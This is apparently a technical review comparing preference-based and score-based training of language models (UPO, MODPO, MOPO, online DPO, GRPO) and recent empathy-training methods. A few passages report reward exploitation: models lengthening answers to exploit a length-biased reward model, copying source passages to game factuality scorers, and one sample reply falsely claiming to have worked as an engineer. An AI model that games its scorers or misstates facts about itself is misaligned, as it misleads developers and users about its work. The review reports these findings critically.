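where $v$ is KTO's value of a response and the advantage $A$ is, as before, the response's score $R$ minus the typical score for its prompt. The KTO term uses the preference labels and ignores the scores, while the likelihood term uses the scores and ignores the labels. The main experiments set $\gamma$ to 0.5 and $\alpha/\beta$ to 5.

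The likelihood term comes from the formula for the best policy. For the score alone, the best policy is the reference policy with each response weighted by $e^{\alpha A/\beta}$, and UPO moves the trained policy towards this target by reducing a KL divergence. In one direction, the divergence averages over the trained policy's responses, which requires new samples during training. UPO uses the other direction, which averages over the target policy's responses, and approximates it by reweighting responses in the dataset. Badrinath and colleagues prove that the combined objective has the intended best policy for the version that needs new samples, but not for the version used in all their experiments.

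The score combines two parts:

$$R = 0.05\,r_{\text{read}} + 0.95\,r_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $r_{\text{read}}$ is the reading-grade reward from the earlier worked example. For $r_{\text{safe}}$, the classifier Toxic-BERT separately estimates the probability that a response is toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting, sexually explicit or an attack on someone's identity. The reward is one minus the highest of these six probabilities.

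These settings give readability very little influence. Two equally safe responses at opposite ends of the reading scale differ in score by 0.05, so the more readable one gets $e^{0.25} = 1.28$ times the weight of the other. A perfectly safe response gets about 116 times the weight of an equally readable but completely unsafe one. But fewer than 5% of the responses in the dataset were unsafe, so most weights were nearly equal and the likelihood term was close to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on both chosen and rejected responses.

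### What the experiment found

Badrinath and colleagues trained five models, three from the Pythia family (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and two from the original Llama family (7 and 13 billion). The training data combined three public datasets of conversations and forum posts. They evaluated the models on 512 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each model response was safer and more helpful than the dataset's chosen response without being needlessly long.

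They measured safety on the most unsafe tenth of the prompts. A new response counts as a violation if, in at least one category, the classifier gave it a probability of being unsafe more than 0.001 higher than the chosen response's. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Method | Used the scores in training | Violations | Readability reward | Judged win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | No | 36.2% | 0.49 | 29.4% |
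| UPO | Yes | 28.2% | 0.51 | 32.3% |
| KTO | No | 45.7% | 0.27 | 20.2% |
| DPO | No | 50.2% | 0.31 | 22.4% |
| Multi-objective DPO (MODPO) | Yes | 46.8% | 0.32 | 22.1% |
| Offline PPO | Yes | 37.1% | 0.41 | 29.4% |
| DRO-V (offline reinforcement learning) | Yes | 39.2% | 0.47 | 29.6% |

UPO's clearest success is on safety, where it cut violations by 8 percentage points from the supervised baseline. The margins of error are about 2 points but may be too small, because one bad response can count as a violation in several categories. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, UPO also did better than DPO when a violation required a probability difference of 0.1, so the result doesn't depend on the very low threshold. Across all prompts, the violation rate was 2.2% for UPO and 2.7% for the baseline.

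UPO beat the baseline on readability by only 0.02, which is within the margin of error, and the two smallest models showed no improvement. One would expect this from a weight of 0.05. When Badrinath and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter model on readability alone, its average reading grade was 6.98, compared with 7.55 for the supervised baseline. So UPO can change a formula-based score, but in this test the change was only about half a school grade.

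Most of UPO's lead over DPO comes from DPO falling below the baseline, which accounts for 14 of the 22 points in violations and 0.18 of the 0.20 in readability. One likely reason is that the preference labels did not always match these objectives. The chosen response was less readable than the rejected one in 54.1% of pairs and less safe in 22.2%. Another is that DPO and KTO produced rambling text on the Pythia models. On the largest of these, their median response was over five times as long as the dataset's chosen response.

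DPO also had no access to the scores. Its results show that training on general preferences doesn't improve readability as a side effect, but they don't show whether DPO could optimise readability if trained to do so. The obvious control would be to relabel every pair according to $R$ and run DPO on the new labels. The paper has no such run, though it would have needed no human labelling because the scores already existed.

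The table also counts against the idea that reinforcement learning makes the difference. Offline PPO and DRO-V trained on the same scores as UPO, and neither beat the supervised baseline on safety or readability. Both are offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset. Badrinath and colleagues left out methods that sample new responses because of their cost, and argued that the money would be better spent on a larger model. In results they quote from the REBEL paper, REBEL won 55.1% of comparisons with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, while DPO won 68.4% with a 6.9-billion-parameter model that cost about as much to train. This argument is reasonable for a developer who can choose the model's size, but it doesn't settle the claim about likelihood methods, which concerns how well different methods optimise a score on the same model.

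### How much of the gain comes from the scores

In another experiment, Badrinath and colleagues replaced the score with a random number between 0 and 1. The 13-billion-parameter model's judged win rate was 47.4% with random scores and 44.8% with the real ones, a difference within the margin of error. They explain that training with random weights is still a form of supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the responses reasonable. UPO's advantage over KTO in win rate therefore probably comes from imitating the dataset, with little or no contribution from the scores.

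The researchers didn't report safety or readability for the random-score run, so we can't tell how much of the improvement on those measures also comes from imitation. There is some evidence that the scores matter. When the researchers varied the weights, the correlation between weight and reward was 0.75 for readability and 0.48 for safety.

The same classifier supplied the training scores and graded the results. Badrinath and colleagues defend this as the most direct way to check whether a method optimises its objective. They are right about that, but the check can't show whether the responses became safer or only received lower probabilities from this classifier. An independent classifier or human raters would help to tell which happened.

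The win rates depended on the judge's instructions. With the researchers' own prompt, which asked for responses that weren't unnecessarily long, a version of UPO built on DPO beat plain DPO by 45.1% to 36.1% on the 13-billion-parameter model. With the standard AlpacaEval prompt, the order reversed, with 58.1% for DPO and 48.9% for UPO. The researchers attribute the reversal to AlpacaEval's bias toward long answers, since win rate and response length had a correlation of 0.90.

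This DPO-based version, which adds the score-weighted likelihood term to the DPO loss, is the best evidence in the paper that a likelihood method can use scores. Compared with DPO alone, it reduced violations from 50.2% to 27.0% and raised the readability reward from 0.29 to 0.43, though that was still below the model's starting value. Imitation may explain part of the improvement, since the supervised baseline for the same model had 34.9% violations and a readability reward of 0.48.

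### What UPO can't do with a bad response

Badrinath and colleagues say that UPO can weight a rejected response up or down independently of the chosen one. UPO can change the size of the weight, but the weight is always positive, as in the reading-level example. Suppose annotators chose a completely unsafe reply of average readability, and the typical score for the prompt is that of a safe reply. The unsafe reply gets a weight of about 0.009. The likelihood term raises its probability very slightly, and the KTO term also raises it because the label is positive.

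A policy gradient with a baseline would directly lower the probability of the unsafe reply. DPO would too, if a pair contained that reply as the rejected response. This matters for a quality like empathy, because a developer may care more about preventing cruel replies than about imitating the kindest ones.

The paper doesn't include a score for empathy, but it informally compares several models' answers to an engineer who felt unfulfilled at work. Badrinath and colleagues found DPO's answer "slightly condescending" and less empathetic, and KTO's more empathetic and understanding. They liked UPO's answer best overall, although it included a false claim to have worked as an engineer. One example is very weak evidence, but the praise for KTO counts somewhat against the claim that methods such as KTO can't maximise empathy without more data.

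### The ranking theorem

Badrinath and colleagues also give a theoretical argument against binary labels. A method that learns only from pairwise comparisons needs on the order of $n \log n$ of them to rank $n$ responses to a prompt exactly, whereas a reward function needs only $n$ scores.

The proof uses a standard result about sorting. There are $n!$ possible orders, and in the worst case each comparison rules out no more than half of the remaining orders, so an exact ranking can take at least $\log_2(n!)$ comparisons. For 25 responses, that is 84 comparisons, while scoring takes 25 scores. Scoring needs fewer judgments because a score can contain several bits of information and a comparison contains at most one.

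The gap is small, a factor of about 3.4 for 25 responses, and it grows only logarithmically. The argument also assumes an accurate reward function. A developer who has one can use the 25 scores to label all 300 possible pairs, which gives DPO every comparison it needs without any more scoring. The theorem therefore shows an advantage of having a scorer, which can be used with either kind of method.

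No one needs an exact ranking of every possible response. Scoring them all is as infeasible as comparing them all, and both approaches rely on the network to generalise from a tiny sample. The theorem also covers only the order of responses. Badrinath and colleagues' example reward function is one divided by the response's rank, which doesn't measure how much better one response is than another. Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem is a much stronger argument about graded objectives.

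### Multi-objective DPO

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, proposed MODPO as a way to train on preferences and scores together. The goal is to maximise a weighted sum of a hidden preference reward $r$ and a known score $R$:

$$w\,r(x,y) + (1-w)\,R(x,y)$$

For the best policy, the implicit reward equals this sum, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the score's share and dividing by $w$ gives the preference reward, which MODPO then puts into the Bradley-Terry model. Let $m$ be the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let $d$ be the same difference in score. The loss for a pair is

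$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{m - (1-w)\,d}{w}\right)$$

If $w = 1$, this is the DPO loss. Otherwise, the score changes the margin needed to fit the human label. When the score favours the chosen response, it accounts for part of the margin, so the policy needs a larger margin to fit the same label.

Badrinath and colleagues argue that this loss fails when the score and the label disagree. In their gradient, with both objectives weighted at 1, the strength of the update is proportional to $\sigma(d - m)$. The update always raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. If the score strongly favours the rejected response, $d$ is a large negative number and the update is close to zero, so the policy barely changes even though the combined objective favours the rejected response.

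Whether this is right depends on the labels. Suppose people prefer reply A to reply B by 1 unit, so they choose A 73% of the time, while a score favours B by 4 units. The combined objective favours B by 3 units. If $p$ is the share of labels for A, and $m$ is now A's implicit reward minus B's, then the average push towards A is

$$p - \sigma(m + 4)$$

At the start of training $m$ is zero. The loss is lowest where the push is zero.

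| Labels for the pair | Push towards A at the start | Margin with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| One hard label for A | +0.018 | None, since the loss keeps falling as the margin grows |
| Sampled from Bradley-Terry, 73% for A | −0.251 | −3 |
| Random, 50% for each | −0.482 | −4 |

The objection is correct when there is only one hard label, and the training update is tiny and in the wrong direction. As in ordinary DPO, a hard label implies an infinitely strong preference, which no finite score can outweigh.

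The objection fails when labels are sampled from a Bradley-Terry model. The 73% of labels that favour A produce very weak updates, while the 27% that favour B agree with the score and produce strong ones, so the average update moves the policy towards B. The loss is lowest at a margin of −3, which is the optimum of the combined objective.

Real datasets fall between these cases because a network pools some information across similar pairs. Pooling helps little when people are nearly unanimous. If 99.9% of people prefer A but B scores 10 units higher, the combined objective still favours B by about 3.1 units, but the average push at the start of training is only 0.001.

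### Training on a score with random labels

The last row of the table is a counterexample to the claim that likelihood methods can't maximise arbitrary objectives. If the labels are random, they contain no preference information, and the loss is lowest when the policy's margin equals the difference in score. Zhou and colleagues prove this in an appendix and note that MODPO can therefore optimise any reward, including one that doesn't come from preferences. The loss needs two scored responses to each prompt, so its requirements are much the same as those of REBEL's regression. The score can be graded and doesn't have to be differentiable, because the loss uses only the difference between the two scores.

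The policy could memorise a fixed random label, as it could any other hard label. A developer could avoid this by drawing a new random label each time a pair comes up, which takes almost no effort, or by using a soft label of 0.5.

Zhou and colleagues tried random labels on a task in which a model answers questions from a Wikipedia passage, with separate scorers for relevance, factuality and completeness. The relevance and factuality scorers were classifiers that gave +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence. MODPO achieved better trade-offs between the three scores than multi-objective RLHF, although the same scorers supplied the training signal and graded the results.

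The main MODPO experiments combined one preference dataset with one other objective. The experiment on the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness used 10,000 examples and a 7-billion-parameter model. MODPO did at least as well as multi-objective RLHF, with better results on helpfulness and slightly worse ones on harmlessness. It also beat two simpler methods that combined DPO models or losses. Training one model with MODPO took 4.0 GPU hours, compared with 13.8 for RLHF. On the question-answering task, MODPO took 9.4 GPU hours, compared with 34.0 for RLHF, and its results were consistently better at a similar distance from the reference policy.

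When factuality or completeness had a high weight, some models also learned the shortcut of copying whole passages from the source. A copied passage contains few false statements and leaves little out, so it could score well on both measures. Zhou and colleagues used only automatic evaluation and list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

MODPO's success here is hard to reconcile with its poor results in the UPO experiment. Badrinath and colleagues suggest that their setting was harder because they used general-purpose scorers instead of reward models trained on expert annotations from the same dataset. They also suggest it was harder because unsafe examples were scarce and many labels conflicted with the scores.

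The scale of the scores is probably another reason. In the UPO experiment, the scores of two equally safe responses could differ by at most 0.05, so MODPO's loss was almost identical to DPO's on most pairs unless the score had a much larger multiplier. The two methods did get nearly the same results. Vanishing gradients seem a less likely explanation. All the scores were between 0 and 1, so if the preference and the score had equal weights of 1, a conflict between them could at worst reduce the initial strength of an update from 0.5 to 0.27. A larger range of scores, or a larger weight on readability, would have tested the method more fairly.

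### Setting a minimum instead of a weight

A developer who wants accurate and empathetic replies may not know how much weight to give each quality. It may be easier to ask for the most accurate model that is at least reasonably empathetic. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025; published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) turns this kind of request into a training method called MOPO.

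MOPO needs a separate set of pairwise labels for each objective, but no numerical scores. It maximises the rate at which the policy's responses win on the primary objective, minus a KL penalty, on the condition that the win rate for each secondary objective stays above a minimum. For one secondary objective, the best policy has the form

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{p(y) + \lambda\,q(y)}{\tau}\right)$$

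where $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ are the response's win rates on the primary and secondary objectives, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ during training. If the policy falls short of the minimum, $\lambda$ increases, and if the policy is comfortably above it, $\lambda$ decreases.

Suppose accuracy is the primary objective, empathy has a minimum win rate of 50%, $\tau$ is 0.1, and the reference policy makes three replies equally likely.

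| | Accurate but cold | Balanced | Warm but vague | Average win rate on accuracy | Average win rate on empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on accuracy | 70% | 50% | 30% | | |
| Win rate on empathy | 20% | 60% | 70% | | |
| Probability with no minimum | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 67% | 25% |
| Probability with a 50% minimum | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 53% | 50% |

Meeting the minimum takes a $\lambda$ of about 0.67. A developer who guessed this weight would have got the same policy from an ordinary weighted sum. MOPO finds the weight for a stated minimum, so developers don't have to train a series of models with different weights and pick one.

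Estimates from a small dataset may overstate how empathetic a policy is. MOPO therefore requires a pessimistic estimate to meet the minimum, and calculates that estimate by giving more weight to the examples on which the policy does badly. It then trains the final policy by weighted imitation of responses in the dataset, which resembles UPO's last step.

Agnihotri and colleagues compared MOPO with DPO on a synthetic problem where they could calculate the Pareto front, the set of policies that can't improve on one objective without getting worse on another. They trained DPO on labels for one objective, on pairs where both objectives agreed, and on labels from a weighted sum. All three versions missed large parts of the front, while MOPO came close to it. They also report that MOPO did better than the alternatives on language models with billions of parameters. A later thesis, *Multi-Objective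 Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), more cautiously describes MOPO as matching or surpassing the alternatives on real data, and leaves a rigorous theoretical analysis to future work.

For empathy, the method replaces numerical ratings with a second set of comparisons, in which annotators choose the more empathetic reply. These additional comparisons are fairly easy to collect. The minimum controls how often the policy's replies win on empathy, not by how much.

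### Preference pairs from an automatic scorer

The simplest way to use scores with DPO is to turn scored responses into ranked pairs and leave the loss unchanged. Katherine Tian and colleagues did this for factual accuracy in 2023, using automatic estimates of each response's truthfulness. Vijay Viswanathan and colleagues did it for instruction-following in 2025, using scores from checklists written for each instruction.

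In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled comparison using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They trained it on two kinds of task and built the DPO pairs for both without human labelling. For mathematics, a program checked whether each final answer matched the reference answer, and each pair combined a random correct response with a random incorrect one. For general chatbot requests, a reward model scored the responses, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring formed the pair.

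The researchers varied how often they updated the model that generated the responses. In offline DPO, all responses came from the starting model. In online DPO, they updated the generating model with the latest weights after every training step, and in semi-online DPO after every 5, 10 or 100 steps. They also trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that scores several responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline.

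| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
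| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The first three columns show the percentage of correct answers on mathematics tests. The last two show chatbot benchmark results. An older version of GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval, and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard.

Offline DPO improved on the starting model in every column, so even the standard form of DPO could optimise for a program's score, even though gradients can't pass through the program. But it achieved only 44% to 56% of online DPO's gain, depending on the benchmark. Both methods used the same loss and the same scorers, so the rest of the gain came from scoring new responses from the model as it trained.

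Online DPO and GRPO were about equally good. Their results on mathematics were within the margin of error, DPO did better on AlpacaEval, and GRPO did better on Arena-Hard. On the chatbot task, GRPO used the reward model's actual scores, while DPO used only the best and worst responses and ignored the size of the gap between their scores. This didn't put DPO at a clear disadvantage, at least with this scorer and model. Comparing offline with online training is therefore more useful than comparing DPO with GRPO, since a likelihood loss did as well as a policy gradient when both had new scored responses.

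In the semi-online experiments, updating the generating model every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step in mathematics. Training can therefore proceed in rounds, which gives people time to rate many responses at once when the objective needs human scoring. However, the same interval was unstable on the chatbot task, where the researchers had to update the model every 5 or 10 steps.

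Online training also made the reward model easier to exploit. The reward model gave higher scores to long answers, and responses became longer during online and semi-online training on the chatbot task. To limit this effect, Lanchantin and colleagues used length-adjusted reward to choose which version of each model to evaluate. In mathematics, the model's word choice became much less varied with every method for which they could measure this reliably.

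Training with only one scorer helped the other task little or harmed it. Online DPO on mathematics alone raised the Arena-Hard score from 27.8 to 34.9, while training on the chatbot task raised it to 50.4. Online DPO on the chatbot task alone reduced Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both tasks together gave 57.3% on Math500, close to the result of training on mathematics alone, and slightly better scores on the chatbot benchmarks than training on the chatbot task alone. DPO can therefore combine a yes-or-no result from a program with a graded score from a reward model in one training run. But each scorer rated responses to its own set of prompts, so the experiment didn't test how to trade off two qualities of the same reply, such as accuracy and warmth.

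## Experiments that train models for empathy

Researchers used reinforcement learning to train language models for empathy before DPO existed. In 2021, Ashish Sharma and colleagues built Partner, a system that edits a supporter's draft message on an online mental-health platform to make it more empathetic. Much of its reward came from classifiers that the researchers had fine-tuned on replies annotated for empathy. Reinforcement learning needed only a numerical score from these classifiers, as it had from the text metrics in the earlier summarisation work.

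A reward like Partner's did little for a newer model. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used one to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and tested the result on EQ-Bench3, where a language model judges responses to difficult social situations. Warmth rose from 10.4 to 11.2 out of 20, but demonstrated empathy fell from 12.6 to 12.4, and the overall score fell from 60.1 to 59.7 out of 100. The model seems to have learned little beyond warmer wording. However, the experiment did not test Partner at its original task, which is editing human drafts.

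### Preference pairs for empathy

DPO needs pairs of chosen and rejected responses, which can be built from existing datasets. EmPO, which Ondrej Sotolar and colleagues published in 2024, builds its pairs from the emotion labels in EmpatheticDialogues, so nobody has to compare two replies. This public dataset has about 19,500 training conversations by crowd workers, each about a situation labeled with one of 32 emotions. For a grieving speaker, for example, the chosen response could be the listener's reply, and the rejected one could be a reply from a conversation about a joyful event.

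Such a pair can teach a model which emotion to address, but little about how to address it well. "Sorry to hear that" and a much fuller condolence would both be better than a reply meant for someone who has just been promoted. The quality of the dataset's replies is also a concern. When the PERM researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 human-written replies from EmpatheticDialogues, its overall EQ-Bench3 score fell from 60.1 to 38.2 and its warmth score from 10.4 to 5.4. DPO might do less damage than direct imitation, because it only has to raise the chosen reply's likelihood relative to the rejected one's. But if the chosen replies are worse than what the model already writes, the pairs give it no example of a better reply.

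Mian Zhang and colleagues released PsychoCounsel-Preference in 2025. They wrote principles for judging a therapist's response, then used them to build preference pairs that compare counselling replies by quality. These pairs are closer to what a developer wants, but they still don't record how much better one reply is than the other. In December 2025, Umucu and colleagues applied DPO to dialogue for caregivers.

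### A reward model trained on contrasts

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy-R1*, instead used pairs of replies to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Their task was to answer long posts in which people describe their troubles. They collected 40,959 questions and 168,470 replies from Chinese counselling platforms and forums. Their reward model turns the question $q$ and a reply $a$ into vectors and measures the cosine similarity $c(q,a)$ between them, which is higher the more closely the vectors point in the same direction. For a good reply $a^+$ and a bad one $a^-$, training minimises

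$$\max\big(0,\; c(q,a^-) - c(q,a^+) + m\big)$$

where $m$ is the margin by which the good reply should win. With a margin of 0.2, similarities of 0.7 and 0.4 give a loss of zero, while 0.7 and 0.6 give a loss of 0.1.

The good reply comes from a professional counsellor. The bad replies are ones with the wrong emotion, sentences that appear often in the dataset, and replies from the same training batch. Many of the replies from the batch presumably answer other people's questions, so a model can reject them by topic alone. The reward may therefore measure relevance more than empathy.

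This reinforcement-learning method also discards the grades. A reply gets a reward of 1 if its similarity is above a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise, plus another point if it follows a set format. If the threshold were 0.6, replies at 0.65 and 0.95 would get the same similarity reward. GRPO samples four replies to each question and compares their rewards, so if all four pass both checks, the rewards provide no signal for updating the policy. With the same reward model, DPO could at least have trained on a ranking of the four.

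Yao and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 200 examples. Each example included a chain of reasoning that covered the person's emotions, beliefs and intentions, as well as a strategy for the reply. Another model wrote each chain, and a psychology professional reviewed it. The researchers then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO.

Twenty members of the public ranked six models' replies to 100 posts. On the new dataset, they put the trained model first 44.3% of the time and its closest competitor, the untrained Qwen3 model with its built-in reasoning turned off, first 16.3% of the time. The paper's conclusion calls this lead nearly fourfold, but 44.3% is only 2.7 times 16.3%. On an older dataset of counselling questions, the trained model came first 37.5% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general-purpose model, came first 28.0% of the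 time.

The rankings are good evidence that people liked the final model's replies, although annotators judged fluency and practical advice along with comfort. Nobody ranked the intermediate versions, so we can't tell how much the reward improved those replies. Yao and colleagues used only automatic measures of word overlap and variety to separate the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The average of these measures was 0.246 for the untrained model, 0.232 after fine-tuning, and 0.262 after both stages.

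### A reward from a simulated user

A reward can also come from a user's reaction. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in conversations with simulated users. DeepSeek-V3 played each user and kept an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward was the score at the end of the conversation, divided by 100.

One of the paper's sample conversations shows the process. It doesn't include scores, so the numbers below are invented. The scenario gives the simulated user a personality, a backstory and a hidden intention. Here the user is an employee whose idea was poorly received in a meeting. The user wants sincere praise and determined support, but is instructed not to reveal this directly. Suppose the emotion score starts at 50.

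In the first message, the employee says that neither colleagues nor the boss liked the idea. The model being trained writes private reasoning, then replies that being shut down in front of everyone must have hurt. DeepSeek-V3 assesses the reply's aim, whether it fits the hidden intention, and how this person would feel about it. It then changes the score by between −10 and +10. A change of +6 brings the score to 56, and DeepSeek-V3 then follows a second prompt to write the employee's next message to match that mood.

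The employee adds that the boss called the idea shallow. The model answers that a professional opinion deserves a fair hearing, and the score rises by 8 to 64. When the employee asks what to do next, the model suggests talking to the boss or presenting the idea again. The advice is reasonable but isn't what the employee most wants, so the score rises by only 1. The employee admits they still lack confidence. The model then says plainly that speaking up took courage, and the score rises by 9 to 74. If the conversation ended there, the reward would be 0.74.

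PPO or GRPO then uses this reward to update the model. With GRPO, the researchers ran four conversations for each scenario. If the other three ended with rewards of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.87, the average of all four would be 0.64. This conversation would be 0.10 above that average, so the update would make all its replies more likely, including the advice in the third reply, which barely helped.

The 500 training scenarios divide fairly evenly among eight hidden intentions. In 57 of them the user wants praise for specific actions, and in 66 the user wants a critical analysis of what went wrong. The same reply could therefore succeed with one user and fail with another, so the model has to infer the user's intention from the conversation.

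Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on 100 new scenarios with the same kind of simulated user. A conversation counts as a failure if the final score is below 10.

| Training | Average final score | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 76% |
| PPO, no private reasoning | 61.7 | 23% |
| PPO, private reasoning | 79.2 | 9% |
| GRPO, no private reasoning | 68.3 | 10% |
| GRPO, private reasoning | 72.0 | 10% |

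Every version improved greatly, but the comparison between the two algorithms is less clear. In the table, PPO scored higher than GRPO with private reasoning and lower without it. Private reasoning made a difference of 17.5 points with PPO but only 3.7 with GRPO. On a sample of 30 test scenarios tracked during training, however, GRPO with reasoning reached 83.8 and PPO with reasoning 79.7, the reverse of their order in the table. The algorithms also had unequal resources, since GRPO ran four conversations per scenario and PPO ran one.

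Training was less effective with a stricter simulated user. In one experiment, the stricter user was more reserved and reacted well to 33.1% of supportive strategies, compared with 52.4% for the standard user. After training with the stricter user, PPO models scored 66.4 on the standard test with private reasoning and 19.8 without it. Models trained with the standard user did better even when tested with the stricter one. This fits the earlier point that sampling helps only if the policy already writes good replies sometimes.

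The main weakness is that the same simulator design provided both the reward and the test. The emotion score is a language model's opinion of how an invented person would feel. The paper calls it "verifiable", but it can't be checked against a correct answer, as the solution to a mathematics problem can. PERM later tested the released RLVER model on EQ-Bench3, where it scored 61.8. The same model scored 60.1 before training, and the best of eight runs of that untrained model scored 61.6. Training raised the score from 13.3 to 79.2 on the simulator test but by only 1.7 points on EQ-Bench3, which suggests that much of what the model learned was specific to its simulated users. However, EQ-Bench3 also measures other skills, and PERM was promoting a competing method, so the EQ-Bench3 result isn't a neutral measure of empathy either.

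### Rubrics and imitation

In *Kardia-R1*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025) provided far more data. They combined 671 user profiles from a public forum about personality with situations from EmpatheticDialogues, and had GPT-4o generate 22,080 conversations. One copy of GPT-4o played the user, another wrote the supportive replies, and a third checked each reply against a rubric. The copy writing the replies could revise each one up to five times. About 19,500 of the conversations were for training.

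The model first learned to imitate the easier conversations through supervised fine-tuning, then trained on the harder ones with GRPO. A third of the reward was for following the required format, a third for naming the right emotion, and a third for a rubric score from another language model, Qwen3-8B. The rubric covered relevance, fluency, empathy, consistency with the user's profile, and safety.

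The researchers also trained versions with supervised fine-tuning alone. GPT-5-mini scored all the models for empathy and the other rubric qualities on a scale that appears to go up to 5.

| Starting model | Before training | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 2.64 | 3.62 | 3.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2.59 | 3.74 | 3.79 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 2.30 | 3.65 | 3.68 |
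| Gemma, 7 billion | 2.41 | 3.68 | 3.75 |

Fine-tuning alone produced 94% to 98% of the gain in empathy. It is the simplest form of maximum likelihood training, so this is direct evidence that a likelihood method can raise an empathy score when the data contain enough good examples. Reinforcement learning contributed more to other qualities, such as consistency with the user's profile, which rose from 4.39 to 4.64 for the larger Qwen model.

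Yuan and colleagues tested the models on conversations from the same GPT-4o pipeline that had produced the training data, which favours imitation, though professional annotators had corrected errors in the test set. Imitation did worse on EQ-Bench3, which differs more from the training data. The PERM researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 replies by GPT-4o-mini, and its overall score fell from 60.1 to 58.8. PERM's smaller dataset may also explain part of the difference in results. Three psychology experts preferred Kardia-R1 to GPT-4o and to a specialised counselling model, but their comparison didn't include the fine-tuned models, so there is no human evidence on what the rubric reward added.

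PERM, the remaining method, uses a psychological account of empathy as a cycle. The supporter understands the other person, expresses that understanding, and the other person feels understood. A language model with a separate rubric for each step, GPT-4o-mini, scores all three. It scores understanding from a written analysis that the model produces before its reply, and the other two from the reply itself. The empathy reward is the harmonic mean of the scores:

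$$r_{\text{emp}} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{r_{\text{understand}}} + \dfrac{1}{r_{\text{express}}} + \dfrac{1}{r_{\text{receive}}}}$$

A harmonic mean stays low if any one score is low. Suppose the model's analysis identifies the grief of the bereaved man from the first section, but its reply still lists five productivity tips. With invented scores of 0.9 for understanding, 0.2 for expression and 0.3 for reception, the ordinary average is 0.47, but the harmonic mean is only 0.32. Points are then deducted under a "bystander" rubric for flattery, repetition and poor sense. If the reply scored 0.8 out of 1 on that rubric, the deduction would be half of the missing 0.2, or 0.1, leaving a reward of 0.22.

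Wang and colleagues trained with GRPO on opening messages from 3,000 EmpatheticDialogues conversations, to which GPT-4o had added a short profile of each speaker and more detail about the situation. Each run took under six hours on four GPUs and cost less than $30 in judge fees. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's overall EQ-Bench3 score from 60.1 to 66.6. The score reached only 62.3 without the rubric for understanding, but leaving out the rubric for expression made almost no difference (66.2). Without the bystander, warmth was higher but the overall score fell to 64.9.

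The abstract reports that people preferred PERM's replies 70% of the time in a blind study, but the detailed results are more mixed. The 68 participants compared PERM with the untrained model and with a model trained on a general-purpose reward model. For prompts from EmpatheticDialogues and from EQ-Bench3, they chose which reply was more empathetic and which handled the situation better. Participants preferred PERM less than 70% of the time in six of these eight comparisons, with margins of error of about 10 points. The highest clearly reported rate was 72.2%, for handling EQ-Bench3 situations better than the model trained with the general-purpose reward. On EmpatheticDialogues, participants found PERM more empathetic than that model 50% of the time.

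The starting model mattered more than the training method. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a newer and smaller model, scored 83.1 before any empathy training, well above every trained version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. PERM raised its score by 2.6 points, to 85.7.

### The missing comparison of DPO with reinforcement learning

None of the papers on RLVER, Empathy-R1, Kardia-R1 and PERM reports a DPO run on its own data. There seems to be no direct comparison of DPO and reinforcement learning on the same empathy data, so the literature doesn't establish that DPO is worse at this task. Comparing results across papers doesn't settle the question, because the papers use different starting models, data and judges.

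PERM's materials would make it fairly easy to compare DPO with GRPO. Researchers could sample several replies to each of the 3,000 messages, score them with the existing rubrics, and run DPO on the best and worst reply to each message. A second DPO run would generate and score new replies every few steps, and a GRPO run would use the same rubrics and the same number of replies. People would then rank the trained models' replies without knowing which model wrote each one. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments on mathematics and chatbot requests, DPO with new samples did about as well as GRPO, and a different result for empathy in single replies would be surprising.

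### Outcomes of whole conversations

RLVER is harder to convert to DPO than PERM because it scores whole conversations, and a DPO pair must contain two responses to the same prompt. Two conversations with the grieving man might start with the same message, but his next message depends on the model's reply, so only the first replies share a prompt and can form an ordinary pair.

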